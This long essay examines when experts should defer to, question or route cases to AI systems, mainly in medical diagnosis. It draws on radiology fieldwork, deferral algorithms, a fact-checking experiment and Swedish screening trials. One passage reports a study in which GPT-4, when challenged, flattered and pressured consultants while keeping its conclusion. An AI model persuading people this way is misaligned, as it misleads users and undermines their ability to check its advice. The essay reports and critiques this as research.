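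An AI can be more accurate than doctors overall without being more accurate in ambiguous cases. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients have a clear condition, which the AI diagnoses correctly 95% of the time and doctors 83% of the time. The other 20 are ambiguous, and the AI and doctors each get 58% of those right. Overall, the AI scores about 88% and the doctors 78%, almost exactly the published figures. A ten-point lead across an emergency department is therefore weak evidence that the doctor treating a possible urinary infection should defer to the AI. It also gives her no reason to trust herself more, since in this example she is wrong as often as the AI in ambiguous cases.

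### Tidy cases and real recoveries

The main objection to all these tests is that the cases were tidier than real ones. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, which covers MIRA and AMIE, notes that "none of the patients were real." MIRA's simulated patients had real histories, but a medical record contains what a clinician thought worth asking, measuring and writing down, so a patient who answers from it gives information that a doctor has already selected. Real patients forget when the pain started, leave out the drug they are embarrassed about and answer a different question from the one they were asked. The tests also present cases as text, so physicians lose whatever they would have learned from seeing the patient.

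A model's training data may also have included the test material. MIRA's cases came from MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database, and another Sheffield researcher, Midhun Parakkal Unni, warned that language models may have been trained on papers based on it. The emergency cases in the MAI-DxO study came from the same family of records.

An earlier study tested AMIE with real patients. According to Xing, the doctors in that study produced more practical and cost-effective care plans than AMIE did, and the newer *Nature* study of AMIE, which returned to simulation, does not address that finding.

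A second part of the objection is that patients want to recover, and a correct diagnosis is only a step towards that. The physician Sumant Ranji responds to the *JAMA* essay along these lines in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Ranji draws on the long experience of people who try to improve hospitals, who distinguish the resources a hospital has, what its staff do, and what happens to patients. Diagnostic accuracy is part of what staff do, and improving it doesn't always improve what happens to patients.

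In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta reports that AI improved diagnoses in a 2026 Kenyan trial but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. This can happen because some patients recover regardless of the diagnosis, some illnesses require the same drug as the one the doctor first suspected, and some patients can't afford the right treatment.

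A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Suppose better diagnosis would reduce the rate of treatment failure from 5% to 4%. That would be a valuable gain, but a trial would need roughly 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Kenyan result is therefore a good reason not to assume that better diagnoses will make patients healthier, but it gives little reason to prefer the less accurate diagnosis.

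### How the defenders answer

Tidy simulated cases may favor the AI even though the doctors in these tests faced the same ones, because the doctors can't see or hear the patient, while the model loses nothing it was using. Results from less tidy cases are a better defense of the AI. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study in *Science* that included actual cases from the Boston hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers scored diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, so the model had to make a diagnosis early, when little was known. It matched and often outperformed the doctors. Because these patients had already been treated, the study couldn't show whether the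 model's diagnoses would have helped anyone recover faster.

The *JAMA* essay cites a randomised trial from 2023 that showed an effect on treatment itself. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care. But insulin dosing is one of the least ambiguous decisions in medicine, because a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last dose was right.

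According to Medical Economics, the defenders also say that live evidence is lacking partly because liability, regulation and payment currently limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients. Critics who demand such trials before giving up supervision are asking for evidence that the supervision requirement makes hard to produce. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays the discussion of how to use it and pay for it. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, took the opposite view in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that physicians have to be in the loop and that nobody with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Whyte may be right about what patients want today, but Grove and Meehl would have asked how often the physician in the loop is right, a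 question few hospitals could answer.

A hospital can study whether doctors are right when they disagree with a model, without putting patients at risk. Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess with consenting patients, who will use it alongside their normal treatment. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. If they also track outcomes for the patients on whom the system and the doctors disagree, they will have the record of good and bad exceptions that Grove and Meehl could not find in 1996.

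## The case for questioning the AI's output before using it

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system can look into the disagreement, as she would with a colleague, before choosing between her own answer and the system's. She can find out whether the system picked up something she missed or made a mistake that she can see. People who favour this approach hope it will catch the AI's errors without throwing away its correct answers.

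The main obstacle is opacity, and *Critical Engagement* identifies three sources of it. A company may keep the workings of its system secret. The user may lack the training to understand them. Or the system may combine so many numbers, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even its developers cannot trace how it reached an answer. An opaque system can still have a known error rate. A radiologist may have read that a tool finds about as many cancers as her colleagues do, but not know why it marked a particular spot on a scan. She then knows how far to trust the tool in general, but not whether this mark is a mistake.

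### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital dealt with this problem. Over ten months, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 cases. The study began in January 2019, so it describes the AI tools of that time. All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, so the researchers could see when someone changed their mind.

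In the chest department, radiologists searched CT scans for nodules, small growths that are common and occasionally cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections of the body, and one scan can show hundreds of small white circles of normal tissue or bone. The radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, perhaps one behind a rib. They worried less about deciding whether a nodule was dangerous, because they had fairly explicit criteria. For example, a nodule larger than five millimetres was more suspicious, and one that had stayed the same size for five years was probably harmless.

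The AI disagreed with the radiologists in most of the cases the researchers saw, usually by circling places they had not marked. The radiologists then went back to the scan, zoomed in on the circle and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly. They also adjusted the contrast to judge the density of the tissue, and looked at the same place on earlier scans. One radiologist checked three circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two circles as protruding bone and rejected both.

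Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists learned whether there was a nodule inside the circle the tool had drawn, but never why the tool had drawn it.

Radiologists in the breast department also worried about missing early cancers, which can be faint specks in pale tissue. But they found it harder to decide whether a spot they had already noticed was malignant. Many of these cases were ambiguous because the spot's size, shape and edges might suggest one answer and the patient's family history another, and colleagues often disagreed about the same mammogram.

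The AI disagreed with the breast radiologists in the large majority of cases, again mostly by marking extra spots. They glanced at the marks and usually dismissed them as false alarms. If a spot looked suspicious to them, they were not reassured when the AI left it unmarked. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. Giving the AI's result more weight might have spared the woman a second visit. Hospitals had a financial reason to buy such tools even if radiologists ignored them, because the US government had required insurers since 2003 to pay for their use in breast screening.

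The paediatric department used AI to estimate bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to give growth hormone to a child who is developing slowly. Radiologists estimate it by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The department's radiologists considered this easy and were keen to have AI help. They were surprised when the tool's estimates matched theirs in only about a third of cases. The tool also gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, which are finer than the steps in the book. The radiologists looked again at the same X-ray and book, found nothing new and rarely changed their minds.

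*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper about the same hospital, suggests that some of these disagreements made no difference to the patient. One radiologist put the bone age of an 18-year-old at 19, while the tool put it at 17 years 4 months, and both results counted as normal. This may explain how a tool could disagree so often with radiologists about the exact age and still match their verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of published test cases. The tool also influenced people who did not defer to it. One radiologist reported a bone age of 13 years 4 months and explained that she had been including months in her estimates since the AI started doing so, though the images in the book had not become any more precise.

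### Why the lung radiologists changed their conclusions

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether radiologists investigated the AI's results depended on how much the tool could reduce their uncertainty, how little time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. Past experience with the tool may also have mattered.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
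| **Time** | Heavy workload | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight assessments a day among 40–50 other cases |
| **Evidence for checking** | Many CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Eight images, earlier mammograms, patient records, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
| **Hardest question** | Have I missed a nodule? | Is this spot malignant? | Which standard image is closest? |
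| **Experience with the tool** | Years of false alarms and occasional real finds | Years of false alarms, with few useful finds | About a year |

Time pressure alone does not explain which radiologists investigated the AI's results in depth. It could explain why the breast radiologists did not, since one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to their day. But the lung radiologists were also overstretched and still took the time to investigate, while the paediatric radiologists did not, though they had about half as many patients as the breast radiologists.

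A shortage of other evidence better explains the bone age case. A radiologist who wondered why the tool had estimated 10 years could only look at the same image again, while the breast radiologists had plenty of images and records to consult. Software that highlights the parts of the hand that most influenced the estimate might have helped the bone age radiologist. It existed for this tool, but the hospital had not installed it, so some of the opacity was avoidable.

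The explanation that best fits all three departments is the kind of uncertainty each one faces. A circle on a scan directs a radiologist to a particular place, which is what she needs if she is afraid she overlooked something. Once she looks, the scan often settles the question. A breast radiologist has often seen the marked spot already. She needs a reason to think it malignant or benign, and the mark doesn't give her one. If this explanation is right, checking the AI's answer works well when a closer look can settle the question, but poorly in ambiguous cases, where two experts can study the same spot and still disagree.

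False alarms made the breast radiologists less willing to look at what the tool marked. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the radiologist finds 4 of them unaided. The tool finds the fifth, but it also marks harmless spots in 400 healthy women. At 100 patients a day, she would see one useful mark every two weeks, so it would be natural to stop paying attention. Yet if each check took a minute, the 400 false alarms would take less than seven hours, which many people would consider worthwhile to find a cancer. But checking helps only if she recognises the cancer when she looks at it, which is uncertain because malignant and benign spots are hard to tell apart.

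The lung tool also produced many false alarms, but its users tolerated them because it sometimes found a nodule they had missed. When a technical fault kept the AI's results for one scan from loading, a radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician. The radiologist went through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without the AI's results. A few real finds may therefore keep experts checking the AI's results despite many false alarms. But the study covered only three departments, which differed in several ways, so it can't establish how much each difference contributed.

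### Ambiguity or opacity

The 2019 paper covered 34 radiologists and over 500 diagnoses, about a third of which involved AI. In it, Lebovitz also described opacity, but explained the findings mainly through ambiguity. The AI added a conflicting opinion to work that had been routine, and the radiologists mostly responded by trusting their own judgement. HBS AI Institute's *To integrate or not to integrate AI for critical judgments*, which gives the abstract of a later version, already presents opacity as the main problem and interrogation practices as the solution.

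The reported behaviour changed along with the explanation. In the 2019 paper, the chest radiologists, like the breast radiologists, paused briefly over the AI's marks and rarely changed their diagnoses. In the 2022 paper, the chest radiologists changed their diagnoses regularly. The later paper draws on about twice as many cases, which may account for the difference. But it supports "regularly" with examples and general descriptions instead of a count, so the contrast between the departments is less certain than the paper suggests. The 2019 paper also reports that some senior radiologists used the cancer tools less consistently than trainees did, while the 2022 paper reports that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

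The two explanations suggest different remedies. Giving reasons with a second opinion should help if the problem is opacity, but if the problem is conflicting opinions, any second opinion will add to it. One incident in the 2019 paper supports the opacity explanation. A trainee in the breast department was worried about a mass, but a colleague thought it was benign and told him to zoom in on a 2012 image, in which the mass had the same uniform shape. He looked and agreed. They worked under the same time pressure as everyone else in the department, but the colleague had pointed to something he could check.

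Radiologists ask colleagues about the cases that worry them, whereas the AI produces output for every case, including the easy ones. A hospital could show the AI's output only when a radiologist asks for it. That would save time, but she wouldn't ask when she felt sure, so the AI could never help her correct a mistake in those cases.

### Changing one's mind and being right

Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell which department made better decisions, because they did not have long-term outcomes for the patients. The lung radiologists felt more certain after checking the AI's results, but certainty is a poor guide to accuracy. Some of the nodules they added may have been harmless and led to needless scans. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore most of the marks they saw.

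The 2022 paper calls the lung radiologists' practice "engaged augmentation" and that of the other two departments "unengaged 'augmentation'", which it describes as close to automation. That description would fit doctors who accepted every result without thinking, but not doctors who ignore the AI, since they make the decision much as they did before they had it.

A record of disagreements and their outcomes, like the one Grove and Meehl wanted, could settle the matter for cancer after several years. Bone age is harder because the usual standard is radiologists' opinion. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) warn against treating labels as objective when the underlying knowledge is uncertain.

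### What reasons could add

The lung radiologists could manage without the AI's reasons because the scan usually contained the answer. When it does not, a doctor needs something else to base her decision on. *Critical Engagement*, by three ethicists from Singapore and Oxford, argues that she can use the AI's reasons for this if she can understand them.

In one of its examples, a doctor favours one treatment and the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic predisposition to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If the AI had drawn a false connection, she might have noticed it. An opaque system could have recommended the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing she could use with her next patient.

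An AI system's reasons can also help experts put tacit knowledge into words. In another example, a nurse senses that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest but can't say why. An AI system reaches the same conclusion and identifies the breathing pattern it is based on. The nurse can now describe that pattern to the doctor and watch for it in future.

According to the article, a doctor who disagrees with a more accurate AI faces a dilemma if the AI gives no reasons. If she keeps to her own plan, she knowingly does what is probably worse for the patient. If she defers, she sacrifices some of her integrity by abandoning her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

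This dilemma is less severe than it looks. Doctors act on blood tests every day without knowing how the laboratory's machines work, and few feel they have betrayed their convictions. A doctor can also partly revise her own estimate. The doctor who put the chance of a urinary infection at 50% could raise it to 67% after a positive result, using only the tool's error rates.

But with an opaque tool, she may not realize that she is counting the dipstick twice. If she could see that the positive result rested almost entirely on the dipstick, her estimate would stay close to 50%, below the treatment threshold of 60%, and she would hold off on prescribing. This is a strong argument for having the AI give reasons, because she could use them to avoid a specific mistake even if she never found an error in its logic.

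Grove and Meehl would probably have worried that showing experts a good model's reasons also gives them more excuses to override it. Seeing the reasons improves an expert's decisions only if bad reasons are a reliable sign of a bad answer.

*Critical Engagement* discusses an imaginary patient for whom an AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, largely because he plays badminton. The article suggests that badminton may stand for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what the patient wants. That conversation might be useful, but the doctor would be supplying her own interpretation. The article itself warns that doctors who fill the gaps in an opaque recommendation may deceive themselves and their patients.

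The article treats understandable reasons as just one advantage of an AI system, which a hospital must weigh against accuracy and speed. Considering those reasons takes time, and in an emergency the delay can do more harm than good. The article cites a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each additional minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. Experiments on whether explanations improve experts' decisions have had mixed results.

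### Language models that argue back

The reasons a language model gives a doctor may support its answer without revealing how the answer arose, so asking for them may help less than it seems to. *Critical Engagement* points out that a justification, which is a case for thinking a decision right, can differ from an explanation of how the decision came about. For example, someone who reports a hated colleague for stealing office supplies can truthfully say that stealing is wrong, even if he made the report out of spite.

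The article compares a language model that justifies another AI's recommendations to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. A patient would learn little from the rhetorician, who could defend bad decisions just as well as good ones. The same worry applies when one model produces both the answer and the reasons. The article also proposes that a language model could explain another AI's workings in plain language, but this would help only if someone had tested the explanations for accuracy, since a doctor can't judge that from how well they read.

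A reason can be useful even if it doesn't show where the answer came from, as long as it points to something the expert can check. Examining the 2012 image would have been just as useful to the trainee if his colleague had really been going on instinct. Whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer matters more when the explanation is that one consideration got more weight than another, because there may be nothing outside the model to check that against.

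Questioning the model further may not help. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh's article for MIT's business school, describes a study in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants challenged its recommendation, it produced more statistics in support, and when they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and kept the same conclusion. Hila Lifshitz, who worked on this study and the radiology study, concludes that the whole human-in-the-loop approach is "compromised".

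That conclusion is too strong for a study of one model and one task. A catalogue of persuasive tactics also doesn't show how often they led someone to a worse decision. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. If it had none, he says, a business student might have defended a recommendation as firmly as GPT-4 did. The model's age is a good reason to repeat the study with current models, but the lack of a correct answer would make the study more relevant to ambiguous cases, where there is no accepted answer to check a one-sided argument against.

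The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. This is closer to what the lung radiologists did, since they examined the scan and could not argue with the tool. The researchers also suggest having a second AI system criticise the first. This may expose weak arguments, but the expert then has to judge between two persuasive AI systems.

A model may also settle an ambiguity before the expert notices it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses what happens when a language model interprets a term that has several meanings, such as "hate speech" or a "qualified" job applicant. "Neglect" is a similar term. If a social worker asks whether a mother's missed appointments amount to neglect, the model may choose one reading and defend it well. She could instead ask it to make the best case for each reading. If the cases are equally convincing, she knows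 not to treat persuasiveness as evidence and can look for facts that would favour one reading, starting with whether the mother worked the night before each appointment.

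## The case for deciding in advance which cases go to the AI

An expert who uses AI has to decide both the answer to a case and whether to trust herself or the AI. Supporters of fixed rules want to remove the second decision. An institution would use past cases to learn where the AI does better alone and where experts do better, then send each new case to whichever has the better record on similar cases. A doctor would either make the final decision or not see the case, so she would never have to ask whether to override a prediction.

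Supporters of this view share Meehl's doubt that experts can pick their own exceptions, but they think experts should follow the model only where tests show that it does better than the experts do.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call this problem "learning to defer", and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a classifier, which answers cases, together with a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the expert. The ideal rejector sends a case to the expert whenever she is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. To learn this, it needs only a sample of her past decisions and the correct answers. If she does well with certain patients because of something she sees in the room, her record will show that she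 does well with them, even if nobody writes down what she saw.

Training the classifier and the rejector together lets the classifier specialise. Suppose experts already diagnose one group of patients perfectly, and the classifier can learn only simple patterns. If it were trained alone, it would have to fit both that group and everyone else, and might do badly on both. Training it with the rejector lets it ignore that group and fit the other patients better.

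In 2023, Google researchers published CoDoC, which learns when to rely on an existing medical AI model and when to defer to clinicians. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds. Google DeepMind (2023) described the test as a "hypothetical medical setting", since no patient's care depended on the result.

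These methods treat the expert's accuracy as fixed, but in practice it may depend on what the AI shows her and which cases she still gets.

### Comparing people with the AI at each level of confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method that takes this into account. The method applies to yes-or-no questions and needs an AI that gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes. If the AI decides alone, it answers yes when x is above 50% and no when x is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x, written max(x, 1 − x). At x = 90% or x = 10%, it is right 90% of the time.

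The other quantity is V(x), the chance that a person who sees the probability x classifies the case correctly. The rule is then:

let the AI decide alone if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise give the case to a person

Someone who used all her information perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, because she could copy its answer and change it only when she had good reason to. So wherever V(x) is lower than what the AI achieves alone, people are making the prediction worse, and the rule gives those cases to the AI.

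In this invented example, a tool for urinary infections assesses 1,000 patients. It gives its answer a 95% probability of being right for 600 of them and 55% for the other 400. Doctors who see these probabilities are right about 88% of the first group, because they sometimes reject a good prediction, and 70% of the second, because they can question and examine the patient.

| | Confident cases (600) | Uncertain cases (400) | Total right |
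|---|---|---|---|
| **AI decides everything** | 95%, or 570 | 55%, or 220 | 790 |
| **Doctors decide everything** | 88%, or 528 | 70%, or 280 | 808 |
| **AI decides confident cases, doctors the rest** | 95%, or 570 | 70%, or 280 | 850 |

To use the rule, a hospital has to measure V(x) by showing doctors calibrated probabilities and checking their decisions against the correct answers. About 1,000 decisions on confident cases would be enough to estimate the 88% to within two percentage points. From V(x), the hospital can predict how well other arrangements would work without trying each one. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, they should be equally accurate when shown "70%" whether that is the precise probability for one case or the average of a group in which half the cases are at 50% and half at 90%.

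The rule as stated also counts all errors equally. An AI that called ovarian tumours benign when they had a 15% chance of being malignant would be right 85% of the time, even though the common threshold for treatment is 10%. For such decisions, an institution should compare the expected harm from each way of deciding. Mozannar and Sontag's method and Agarwal and colleagues' method both allow for this.

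### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at a $20 prize. They also saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. To calibrate these probabilities, the researchers sorted the model's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

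Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and they would have got 73.3% right by copying the AI. But the results differed greatly depending on whether the AI was confident or uncertain. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than the AI alone. Between those values they did better, and at 50%, where the AI was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

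The researchers used these results to predict how accurate five policies would be, and in September they tried all five on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the share of true statements among the cases they get | 74.8% | 74.7% |
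| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points. The largest miss was for people without AI advice, who did better than expected, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also somewhat easier for people.

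The best policy was 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's advice, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. These gains are modest, but the policy also cut the time people spent per statement, averaged over all statements, from 45 seconds to about 20.

Once the AI was deciding the confident cases, showing people its probability for the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Participants were about as accurate when they saw 40% as when they saw 60%, since neither figure was very informative. The researchers calculated that an ideal formula using both the AI's probability and the participants' own would reach 75.3%, barely more than the best policy. In this task, dividing the cases by rule therefore achieved nearly all the accuracy that people and AI could reach together. Showing people the AI's probability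 helped much more when they had to decide every case, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

Participants lost accuracy mainly because they overrated their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1 points.

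The participants were members of the public with no training in fact-checking, so the results don't show how doctors or judges would behave. An earlier study of professional radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, found the reverse bias. The radiologists judged their own information about right but gave the AI's too little weight. Either bias can push V(x) below the AI's accuracy, so the rule might work for both groups, but the cut-offs would differ, and a hospital would have to measure its own doctors to set them. The statements in the fact-checking study also had answers that someone could look up, which makes them uncertain rather than ambiguous.

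### What changed with a better model

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They combined the V(x) they had measured in 2024 with Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements, so they didn't need new participants. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The rule would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and their help would add 0.4 points to the accuracy of the AI alone, down from 2.3. If people decided everything with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

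Even 0.4 points may be too high. In 2024, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably explains part of people's advantage on uncertain statements. Sol has already searched, so the statements it is still unsure about may be ones where another search doesn't help. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels, so Sol's accuracy may be above 86.4%.

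The same change of model could have a different effect in a clinic. A better model can take over tasks that rely on information it can also get, such as searching the web. But it can't use what a doctor learns by examining a patient unless someone records it. The number of cases a hospital should leave to doctors therefore depends on where their advantage over the model comes from, and the hospital has to measure that advantage again whenever the model changes.

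### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers tested a way to divide work between AI and radiologists. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening or screening in which AI software scored the risk of each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 still went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% went to one radiologist. Radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious spots in the higher-risk examinations.

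*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in a trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. But screening can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one, and which tend to be more aggressive.

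*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 with AI and 93 without, a 12% reduction. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial does show that reading less did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

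Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial could count only cancers found at screening or in the interval after it, so its measured sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if some would never have caused harm. However, the improvement appeared in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to the tissue where they began, which makes it less likely that the additional cancers were mostly harmless.

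The AI in this trial determined how many radiologists would look at a woman's images but never cleared her by itself, which is a more cautious form of the rule. Because the trial introduced the scores and the marks together, we can't tell which of them led radiologists to more cancers. Radiologists in the American breast department that Lebovitz and colleagues studied had dismissed most of the marks they saw. Better software may have made the difference in Sweden, or it may have helped radiologists to know that an examination was among the riskiest tenth.

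### Combining independent judgments by formula

An institution can also have the expert and the AI judge a case separately, and decide in advance how to combine their answers. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, or more.

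Diagnosis is harder to combine than a yes or no, because there are thousands of possible answers. A team led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin found a way to do it. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases and over 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. Software then matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis on a list earned a score:

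score = weight of whoever made the list × 1 / position on the list

The formula adds up the scores for each diagnosis and ranks the diagnoses by total. The researchers gave better models higher weights, which they calculated on a separate set of cases, and gave all physicians the same weight.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a doctor's first choice scores 1, a model's first choice scores 1.2, and second choices score half as much. The doctor lists pulmonary embolism, then pneumonia. The model lists heart failure, then pulmonary embolism. Pulmonary embolism gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, heart failure 1.2 and pneumonia 0.5. The doctor's first choice wins, although the model has the greater weight, because the model ranked it second.

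One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. The combination helped because the physician and the model made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a physician included it in 30–38% of cases. When both were wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong answer, so combining their answers reinforced correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones.

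The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so the benefit is probably smaller with today's models. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in real clinics, because an editorial board chose the cases partly for their teaching value and may have left out many everyday cases.

A simpler method, which needs no weights, is to have a person and an AI judge the case separately and a second person break the tie if they disagree. If all three were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the final answer would be right almost 90% of the time. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated this using decisions people had already made in ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to rearrest. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing one person the AI's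 advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

When the AI disagreed with people and was right, those who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person, brought in as a tie-breaker without seeing the advice, agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, people who had its advice rejected it 80% of the time, and the tie-breaker disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time. The cases that mislead the AI evidently mislead people too. Using a tie-breaker did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the method is riskier where the AI is often wrong. Part of its advantage comes from extra work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person.

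Combining the expert's judgment with the AI's has a clear advantage over sending each case to one of them, because it can use evidence from both. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the expert and the AI each hold a different part of the evidence, and each is right half the time. Accuracy stays at 50% whichever one gets the case, but a model that has both parts does better. Agarwal and colleagues found that combining gained almost nothing in fact-checking. It could matter more when a social worker knows why a mother missed her appointments and the AI's data show only that she missed them.

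### Where a rule set in advance can fail

Calibration is measured across a group of cases, so a tool can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about some of them. Imagine 1,000 patients whom the infection tool diagnoses with 95% confidence. It is right for 97% of the 950 ordinary patients but only 57% of the 50 with a transplanted kidney. In total it is right about 950 times, which matches its stated confidence, so a routine check would find nothing wrong. A rule based only on the tool's confidence would automate all 1,000 cases, including those of the transplant patients.

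The hospital can exclude transplant patients from automation only if someone thinks of them in advance. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, an unusual fact can make a prediction wrong, but in an automated case no one is there to notice it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an institution can recalibrate an AI as its cases slowly change. But after a sudden change, such as the arrival of a resistant strain of bacteria, the tool could make many confident mistakes before enough results came in to correct it.

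Some of the mistakes AI makes confidently would be obvious to a person. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* considered what would happen if nobody read the half of examinations that the software scored as least risky. Screening would have missed seven cancers, about a tenth of the total, and a panel of radiologists judged six of the seven clearly visible.

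Newer software does better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the program on 117,709 examinations. The version used in MASAI gave scores of 1 to 7 to about two-thirds of them, and radiologists had found cancer in 32 of those, or one in 2,500. With the later version, the number fell to 10, or one in 8,000. Whether saving so much of the radiologists' time justifies missing one cancer in 8,000 examinations is a question about values, like the choice of a treatment threshold. The two versions also used the scale differently. The older one gave its lowest score to 12.2% of examinations and the newer one to 9.0%, so a hospital that kept its old cut-off after an update would be following a rule it had never tested.

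High confidence alone is not enough to justify automation. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves this for combining predictions when nothing more is known about how they relate. An AI that is right 99% of the time on a group of cases should not take them over if doctors are right 99.9% of the time on the same cases, so the rule requires V(x) as well as x. But measuring V(x) requires correct answers, and there may be none that everyone accepts for the social worker's file. A model might also be 95% sure about a family that experienced social workers would disagree about, and the rule would then treat an ambiguous case as routine.

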